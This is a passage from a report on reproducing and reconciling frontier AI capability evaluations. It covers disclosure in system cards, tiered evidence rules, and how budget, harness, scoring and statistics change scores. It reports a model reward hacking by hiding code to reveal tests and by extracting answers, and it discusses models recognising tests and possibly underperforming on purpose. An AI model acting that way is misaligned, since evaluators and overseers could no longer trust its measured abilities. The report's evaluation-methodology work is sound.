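| Tasks | The purpose and outline of each task | Sample items, and details that Anthropic left to earlier cards |
| Harness and tools | Computing hardware and software libraries for the automated CB-2 tests | Prompts and agent software |
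| Budget and attempts | Tokens, time and eight attempts for each automated CB-2 test | Hours that the expert red-teamers spent |
| Elicitation tried | Results with extra material, such as reports on earlier attempts | Prompts tried, and scores at a range of budgets |
| Scoring and exclusions | Metrics, expert rating scales, and an outside grader for one test | The experts' transcripts and the reasons for their ratings |
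| Human comparison | 57 people on an RNA design task, with their time limit | A comparison group for the task on virus shells |
| Uncertainty | Results of individual runs | Runs below the median human score, which some charts leave out |
| Link from score to conclusion | A benchmark for each automated test, and the weaknesses behind the verdict | What the experts would have had to find to reverse the verdict |

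This is far more than the 2025 reports gave. But even a detailed card can confuse a second team about which model the lab tested. Anthropic writes in its summary that all the evaluations in the section used the final version, but in the detailed account it writes that several scores came from the earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. Anthropic adds that this earlier version still occasionally refused or underperformed, and that some weaknesses may be more pronounced in it than in the final model.

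Anthropic also disclosed that it had updated its software for the virology test. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new software, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, so their order reversed. Anthropic considers differences of this size unimportant, which is reasonable when the average human expert scores 0.221. But without the disclosure, a team still using the old software might have spent days trying to find out why its scores didn't match Anthropic's.

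The larger difficulty is that a second team could reproduce every automated score without testing Anthropic's conclusion. Mythos 5.1 passed at least the lower benchmark on both automated tests for CB-2, which Anthropic treats as necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold because experts had found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and unreliable technical estimates. The card gives the least detail about the experts' work. They rated scenarios that they themselves had developed with the model. Of three chemistry experts, two compared the model's help to that of a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. With a different third expert, the panel might have looked unanimous.

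*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary, agrees with Anthropic's verdict but objects that it depended too heavily on a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten. It also estimates that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources on the RNA task, where the model's million tokens would cost about $50. This estimate was possible only because Anthropic had published the budget. The review's strongest complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological claims, although outsiders had checked its claims in other areas.

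### What a lab cannot publish

Some details on the list would be dangerous to publish. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that assemble into a harmful virus but pass the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A good answer could help someone carry out the attack, and a detailed question might tell an attacker which steps matter. The danger does not fade with time, so a lab may never be able to release this material.

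Elicitation methods can be hazardous too. If testers find a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, publishing it would give every user the same method. This reason for secrecy no longer applies once the lab fixes the weakness or withdraws the model, so the lab could promise to publish the method then.

Publishing test questions causes a different problem, because later models may train on them. Another team can safely see such questions if it keeps them private. Publishing one example also does little damage, as Reed and colleagues point out, and readers can judge a test's difficulty much better from an example than from a description. If the example is hazardous, the lab can black out the pathogen's name and the key steps.

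Labs may also withhold elicitation details to protect their commercial value. This is a weaker reason, since disclosure would harm only the company, and it gives labs a motive to describe ordinary trade secrets as security risks. Most items on the list raise no such conflict. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many attempts a model had, how the lab counted crashed runs, or what the human participants earned. A lab that withholds these details should have to explain why.

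### Tying the strength of a claim to its evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They propose a three-tier rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would list each safety claim in a "claim inventory", along with the tier they want and the evidence needed to check the claim.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
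|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary, the reasons for any redactions, and a statement of what the reviewers covered | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, and never a conclusion that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

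Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an unusual restricted tier, which would let authors keep dangerous evidence entirely secret if they "right-scale" the claim, meaning they reduce it to what such evidence can support. Conference reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, and the confidential panel could decide that material is safe enough to publish.

Suppose this rule applied to Anthropic's CB-2 claim, and nobody outside the company could examine the transcripts and notes from its work with experts. Anthropic could still report that its experts had found the model's ideas weak, but it could not conclude from this that the model was below the threshold. If a confidential panel read the transcripts and agreed with the ratings, Anthropic could draw that conclusion, with a note of what the panel had checked.

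Full publication would expose a claim to the most critics, including those no lab would invite. Stein-Perlman describes cyber tests on which other researchers raised the performance of one of Meta's models from 5% to 100% through better elicitation. They could find Meta's mistake because they could redo the tests. Publication should therefore be the default for many cyber and reasoning tests, but it is a poor rule for biology, where a single published protocol could do harm that no correction would undo.

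Private review avoids that harm, but readers have to trust reviewers whom the lab may have chosen and whose errors nobody else can find. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor private disclosure, which it argues cannot create trust on its own. A private review also adds little to later research if the next team can't learn which methods worked.

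The tiered rule is better than either policy on its own because it gives a lab a reason to find reviewers. A lab that shows its evidence to nobody may not claim the reassuring conclusion. Few claims should need the restricted tier. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a working test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, which a government institute with cleared staff could often examine safely.

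The rule needs some changes before it could govern release decisions. It should not weaken warnings. If a lab has secret evidence that its model can help build a weapon, it should act on that evidence at once, even if nobody outside can check it. The controlled tier also covers everything from reading a summary to rerunning the whole test, and readers need to know which kind of review took place. Unlike a conference paper, a system card can be published without anyone's approval, so a regulator or government institute would have to enforce the tiers, or customers and insurers would have to refuse claims that did not follow them.

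### Sharing evidence without publishing it

A lab can use a sealed task set, in which an outside organisation holds the answers and marks the submissions. Anthropic did this with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one task, the model received 1,000 unpublished sequences for the protein shell of a virus and predicted which of them would assemble correctly. It submitted its predictions to Dyno's system once and could not revise them. A second team could take the same test without seeing the answers.

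If the model runs on the lab's servers, the lab learns the test questions even when they are sealed. The organisation that holds the questions therefore needs to get the lab's promise not to train on them, and to add some new ones each round. Sealing can also hide errors in the answers, so independent experts should check them before the questions are sealed and drop any question they can't agree on.

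The virus task is also a harmless stand-in. The virus, AAV, does not cause disease, and researchers use it to deliver gene therapy. Predicting whether its shell will assemble draws on some of the skills needed to modify a dangerous virus. But a stand-in supports a claim about weapons only if scores on it rise and fall with scores on the dangerous tasks. A cleared team could test several older models on both kinds of task and publish only how closely the scores correlate. If the correlation is weak, a low score on the harmless task offers little reassurance.

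Reviewers bound by confidentiality can examine material that should not be published. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* suggests giving an outside assessor all the non-public data behind a verdict, along with answers to follow-up questions, as SecureBio had for a recent Anthropic risk report. The assessor's public statement should list what it saw, what the lab withheld, whether it recounted any results or reran any tests, and where it disagreed. An assessor can find a gap in the lab's argument by reading the lab's documents, but usually needs the original transcripts to find a miscounted success.

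Labs can also publish partial transcripts. For a hacking test, a lab could black out the attack code and keep the order of the model's actions, the tokens used at each step, the error messages, and the point at which the run ended. Readers could then tell whether the model failed because it had no other approaches to try or because its tools crashed. Someone outside the lab should pick the runs to publish at random, so that the lab can't choose the most reassuring ones. A reviewer bound by confidentiality could compare the edited transcripts with the originals to confirm that the lab removed only hazardous material.

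Cryptographic commitments let a lab or an outside team prove that it fixed its plan before it saw any results, without revealing the plan. They rely on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to make another file that gives the same one. The process has four steps:

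1. The team writes down its tasks, budget, exclusion rules and threshold, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through the hash function and publishes the resulting string with a date.
3. It carries out the tests.
4. It releases the file, or shows it to confidential reviewers, who hash it again and check that the strings match.

The random number prevents guessing. If the file contained only a threshold between 0% and 100%, anyone could hash all 101 whole numbers and see which one matched.

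A team can also hash each task separately and later reveal only some of them. Suppose it has 40 tasks and eight are faulty. An outsider who picks five at random to inspect has about a 69% chance of getting at least one faulty task. The other 35 stay secret, so they can still be used to test the next model.

Like preregistration, a commitment doesn't prove that the team hadn't already run the tests in private, or that it followed its plan. A dishonest team could publish commitments to ten different plans and later reveal only the one that suited its results. To prevent this, the organiser can keep a public register of every commitment for a given claim and require each team to open all of its own, at least to confidential reviewers.

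## How the test setup changes the measured capability

Two teams can have the same checkpoint and a full account of the lab's methods and still report different scores, because each has to decide what budget to give the model, what software to put around it, and which runs to count. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as belonging to a whole configuration, including the tasks, the information available to the model, the environment, the harness, and the budget. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same. Teams also make choices after the runs, when they score the results and analyze them statistically.

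### Budget

An agent working on a long task uses tokens to read output, try approaches and recover from its own errors. If it runs out of tokens before finishing, the attempt counts as a failure, even if it was close to succeeding. AISI has measured how the token budget affects performance on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on these ranges by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million.

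A token budget that is large enough for short tasks can cut a model off before it finishes long ones, so the test understates what the model can do. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. One of the ranges, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

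The effect of the test setup is easiest to see in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that it can complete with a set reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Evaluators estimate it by running the model on many tasks of known length, fitting a curve of success rate against length, and finding the length at which the curve crosses the chosen percentage.

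The 80% horizon of the best models on AISI's cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress look faster, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Other kinds of task respond differently to extra tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity.

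| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

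The small gains at the bottom of the table have different explanations. Evaluators already run the two software tests with large budgets, so most of the benefit comes before the table's starting point. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on these tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger barely raised scores. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and a model giving medical advice has no comparable check to run. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain of the five because it is based on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

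A budget also limits how many answers a model may submit. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in each run and counted the run as a success if any of them was correct. Scores were 6 to 17 points higher than when only the first submission counted, depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. Immediate feedback is realistic for much hacking, because an attacker can see whether an exploit has worked. It is less realistic for a novice trying to follow a laboratory protocol, who may not discover a mistake for weeks.

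To find out whether a budget was large enough, a team can plot the score against tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of this curve as

*g* = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They describe growth below 1 point as weak. If a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, *g* is about 10, and the team has found a lower bound. By this measure, all ten models in AISI's set of capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

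A team can plot success rate against token budget from its existing transcripts, without new runs. For a budget of 5 million tokens, it counts every run that had not yet succeeded by that point as a failure. This is only an approximation, because an agent told it has 50 million tokens may work at a different pace from one told it has 5 million.

Large token budgets are affordable for most cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that a run with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, ten runs on each of 40 tasks would cost about $4,000. But success rates in AISI's tests rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain of the same size costs about twice as much as the last.

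Irregular proposes choosing a token budget by cost per success. With a very small budget there are hardly any successes, so each one is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a claim about criminals who want a return on their money, but too low for a claim about a government that wants to get into a particular network whatever the cost.

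### Harness

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run soon exceeds that limit. The harness then determines which text the model can still read. A common method is compaction, where the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier text. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges with a harness that used compaction. Without it, a model may lose a password it found an hour earlier and appear unable to finish the attack.

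The largest recent effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that give the player no instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at each reasoning setting.

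| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. Teams that change one setting at a time can miss this kind of interaction, so they should test at least a few combinations. The best adapter run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap between the two setups. On games that the model solved with both, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

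The gap persisted in the next model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026, but Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup as 70.3%. The models' ranking also depends on the harness. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, slightly behind GPT-6.2, but another of Mowshowitz's November posts puts Fable 5.2 ahead, with 79% on the standard setup.

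ARC Prize publishes both results because the Standard harness allows controlled comparisons between models, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs a result that includes those features.

Sometimes a change of harness makes little difference. METR measures most time horizons with two simple harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, and critics suspected that Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, would give much higher results. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe is more elaborate. One copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the harness carries out the best one.

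In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier ones from ReAct and Triframe, respectively. It tested the differences by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times to see how often the result changes. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if there was a difference, Codex was probably worse. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

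METR attributes this to its tasks running unattended, whereas people normally use these products interactively and check the work as it goes along. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also ran the two products with rough wrappers, and thinks small improvements to these could have raised the products' scores moderately.

These results are compatible with the large gap on ARC-AGI-3. ReAct and Triframe already gave the models the tools and memory they needed, so a more polished product added little, whereas the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 discarded reasoning the model could have used. Less capable models may also need more support. The research group Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software test described earlier, changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking,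 an open model.

METR's method of looking for faults would suit any replication. METR first read the transcripts of tasks on which the new harness did much worse than the old one. Some of the failures were correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because they contained a space or a line break. METR rescored them, but a team that compared only the total scores would have attributed those failures to the harness.

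### Scoring

Reward hacking is now one of the largest sources of disagreement about model scores. Discounting it roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with ReAct. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

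The wide range of estimates that METR gave for GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon comes from three ways of treating these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting those runs as failures is the cautious choice for a claim that a model can do something, but the less cautious one for a claim that it can't, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work properly. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model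 cheats, so two teams could see different rates of cheating with the same checkpoint.

Even when an agent passes the tests without cheating, its work can be worse than the score suggests. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the automatic tests. Given the same runs, a team that used the maintainers' standard would therefore report about half the success rate of a team that used the tests.

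Some evaluators use a second model to grade answers or to play a customer that the tested model has to deal with. Epoch AI warns that the choice of second model can have a sizable effect on the score. Teams can measure the effect of a change of grader without rerunning the tested model, by having both graders mark the same stored answers.

Reviewing transcripts takes people as well as software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them. When two teams disagree about a total score, they should first compare their lists of disqualified runs.

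### Statistical model

Some headline figures depend on a further calculation. METR assumes that a model's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so it depends heavily on the slope. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6 and 3 hours if β is 1.

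Until March 2026, METR's software also applied a penalty to steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the set, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty, with no change to the models' answers, cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

In the same month, METR fitted other reasonable curves to the same data, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Much of this sensitivity came from occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. This happened because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough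 to account for those failures.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. One attempt to correct for this noise lowered the time horizons of the strongest models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. The human times also depend on the averaging method. METR takes the geometric mean of several people's times on a task, and using the arithmetic mean would have made the times about 25% longer.

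The choice of tasks introduces more uncertainty than any of these calculations. METR has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and a different selection could easily halve or double an estimate. Its published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and changed or removed other tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on, or wrongly scored.

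METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If one team reports 20 hours and another reports 30, they probably disagree because their fitted curves differ beyond the data. They can check by exchanging run-by-run results and fitting each other's curves. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so other teams can run this check on its estimates.

### Prompts, sampling settings and hosting

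Even a simple test can be set up in different ways. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, so an evaluator needs little more than a prompt and a way to read the answer. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running it and found that each had its own instructions. They also differed in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token.

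Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models and got average scores from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much. With 198 questions and a score near 77%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. A team should therefore repeat the same setup a few times before attributing a gap of this size to the prompt. Epoch AI finds that prompts can matter much more in agentic tests, where instructions affect every step of a long run.

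Faults in hosting are easier to overlook, since the evaluator never sees the computers that run the model. Many companies host the same open models online, and Epoch AI found that a model's score varied with the host. Some services were overloaded and returned errors, which Epoch AI chose to count as wrong answers for this comparison. Others returned empty replies or cut answers off before they reached the length limit the evaluator had set. In one case, the reasoning effort setting was lost between an intermediary and the host, so the model performed the same at all three levels. These problems were more common with new models, which evaluators most want to test, than with established ones.

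The interface used to access a model can affect its score, even when the model's developer runs the model. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of conversations with a simulated user, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use. OpenAI reported that using its newer interface raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

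Every outside team testing an unreleased model has to use the lab's servers, so a fault in them can affect every team's results. Before testing anything new, each team should run an older test with a well-established score over the same connection and count the empty, shortened and failed replies.

Despite these possible errors, independent results often match the companies' own. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own measurements.

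| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

None of the differences between the eight published scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant, though six of the published scores are slightly higher. Another evaluator produced the published score for Mistral Large, and the company endorsed it. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed an exaggeration of 4 points. Still, the observed gaps are too small to change anyone's view of these models. It is less clear whether the same agreement would hold for agentic tests, which involve many more setup choices than multiple-choice tests.

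### Broken tasks and the dispute over o3

OpenAI and an outside tester, Epoch AI, reported different scores for OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with OpenAI's support. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25% of the problems (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got a score of about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

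BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI's explanation that one team's score might come from an early set of 180 problems and the other's from a later set of 290. The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, wrote that the public version was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

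The tasks, the checkpoint and the budget all differed, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much each had contributed. OpenAI could have answered this question by running the December version on the later problems. Later checkpoints can also do better than earlier ones with the same name, as UK AISI found when a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that no model had finished before.

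The dispute is over, and the version of the test that caused it has been replaced. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors and that 338 problems remain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the research-level problems, so even the hardest part of FrontierMath can no longer distinguish between the best models.

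Broken problems usually lower scores, because a model can give the right answer and be marked wrong. If the official answer were wrong for a third of the problems, a perfect model would score about 67%. Broken problems can also raise scores, for instance when a file containing the answer is left in the test environment. A problem that every strong model fails is worth checking, especially if the models all give the same answer.

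Sometimes the environment fails before the model can start. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from about 67% to 71%. This range is narrow, but it would be wide if half of a small set of cyber tasks could not be run.

### Contamination

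A model can score well because its training data contained the answers, or because it finds them online during the test. Epoch AI points out that an agent with web access may find the original dataset or a copy of it, so evaluators have to keep extending their list of blocked sites. Evaluators can check whether this happened by reading a log of the agent's searches. It is harder to check from outside whether the training data contained the answers, and the usual method is to compare results on public and private tasks.

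In March 2026, METR re-estimated models' 50% time horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that were public. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which looked like strong evidence of contamination.

When METR then looked at individual tasks, it found that almost the whole effect came from a handful of public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of METR's public tasks. Opus 4.6 was also particularly good at other problems that involve making a program run faster or better, as these tasks do. METR concluded that the effect arose because a few tasks had a large influence on the estimate. Another team that ran the same comparison without looking at individual tasks might have accused Anthropic of training on the test.

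### Refusals and test awareness

Counting refusals as failures can make a model look less able than it is, as GPT-5.4's two success rates in the self-replication test showed. Excluding refusals can also mislead, because a model may refuse the most dangerous tasks, which are often the hardest.

When a model refuses some runs, a team can report the range of success rates it might have had without refusals. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 runs and succeeds in 40 of the other 80. Its success rate would have been 40% if all the refused runs had failed and 60% if they had all succeeded. If the danger threshold is 50%, the team can't tell whether the model meets it until the team repeats the refused runs on a version without refusals.

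A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, or behave better than it otherwise would. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study that used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

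It is much less clear whether a model's suspicion changes its capability scores. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the model showed signs of suspicion only when a high score seemed likely to block its release, and OpenAI reports none in the comparison samples. Yet the model scored 100% on two of the tests and 99.6% on the third, so its suspicion had no visible effect on its performance. This is reassuring about GPT-5.5 in that situation, but the comparison can only detect deliberate failure if the model fails more often when given a reason to. A model that always held back on dangerous tasks would get the same low score in both conditions.

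### What to check when scores differ

The effect sizes in this table come from different tests and models, so they show how much each setup choice can change the measured capability, but not which choice matters most in general.

| Choice | Usual direction of error | Size seen | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Score too low | Up to 59% on cyber ranges; 0.3 points on HealthBench | Plot score against tokens and see whether it is still rising |
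| Harness | Too low if the model loses memory or tools | 70.3% or 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3; no clear difference in METR's comparison | Run a second harness on some tasks and read the runs that differ most |
| Reward hacking | Too high | About 13 hours or 6 for GPT-5.4 | Review the transcripts of successful runs |
| Success rule | Too high if the rule is loose | Maintainers would reject about half of the code that passed | Have experts judge a sample of successes |
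| Statistical model | Either way | Correction of up to 20%; other curves up to 35% lower | Fit several curves to the same runs |
| Prompts and temperature | Either way | 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, within chance | Repeat identical runs to measure chance |
| Hosting and interface | Too low | 23 points on tau-bench | Rerun a test with a known score and count failed replies |
| Refusals | Too low | 33% or 15% for GPT-5.4 | Count refusals separately and use a version without them |
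| Contamination | Too high | 40% drop for Opus 4.6 on private tasks, probably for another reason | Compare public and private tasks one by one |
| Broken tasks | Usually too low | Errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems | Inspect tasks that every strong model fails |
| Test awareness | Too low if the model holds back | Suspicion in 52% of samples, with almost no loss of score | Run the same tasks with and without a reason to fail |

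## Analysing and reconciling results from several teams

When teams report different scores, they need to know how much of the difference comes from chance and how much from their own choices before they can decide whether a claim has replicated.

### Separating teams, tasks and luck

A simple model treats the result of one run as the sum of four parts:

result = true value + team effect + task effect + run effect

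The true value is the average that all reasonable setups would give over all the tasks the claim covers. The team effect is the shift due to one team's harness, prompts, budget and scoring. The task effect reflects how hard the task is, and the run effect is the luck of a single attempt. If *k* teams each run the same *m* tasks *n* times, the variance of their average score is

τ²/*k* + ω²/*m* + σ²/(*kmn*)

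where τ is the between-team spread, ω the standard deviation of the task effects, and σ the standard deviation of repeated runs on one task. The formula given earlier did not treat tasks separately. Extra runs shrink only the last term, and extra teams do nothing for the middle one, because they all face the same tasks.

Each team can calculate a standard error from its own results, but this leaves out the team effect, which is the variation caused by differences in the teams' choices. The organiser can detect this effect by comparing the standard deviation of the teams' scores with their standard errors. If the two are similar, chance may explain all the differences between the scores. If the standard deviation is much larger, the teams' choices are also affecting the scores.

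In a November 2024 pilot, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the model scored 73.3 in the UK institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US institute's. The standard deviation of these scores is about 4.7 points, while the reported margins of error were only 0.4 for the UK and 0.3 for the US. Chance therefore accounts for about 0.1 of the total variance of 22, which leaves τ, the standard deviation between teams, at about 4.7. The US result alone, 82.7 ± 0.3, would have made a score of 77.5 seem practically impossible.

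Three teams are too few to measure τ precisely. If team effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 2.5 to 30 points, though even the low end is six times the larger margin.

The institutes had also deliberately used different prompts to see how much prompting mattered. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, Singapore added four examples, and the US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The 4.7-point difference therefore shows how much prompting can change scores on this test, and teams that had not deliberately varied their prompts might have got closer results.

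*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the effect of a choice such as the scoring method shrinks only when evaluators average over several designs, so more data would not have closed the gap between the teams' results.

### Matching the error to the claim

The task term matters only if the claim extends beyond the tasks tested. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A claim about small company networks in general is about a wider population, so its margin of error has to account for which networks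 were tested.

Repeated runs on the same tasks provide less information about the wider population of tasks than their number suggests. On one code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs on the same task. At those values, ten runs on each of 40 tasks provide about as much information as one run on each of 42 to 63 tasks. A team that treated its 400 runs as independent would report a margin of error about a third of the correct size.

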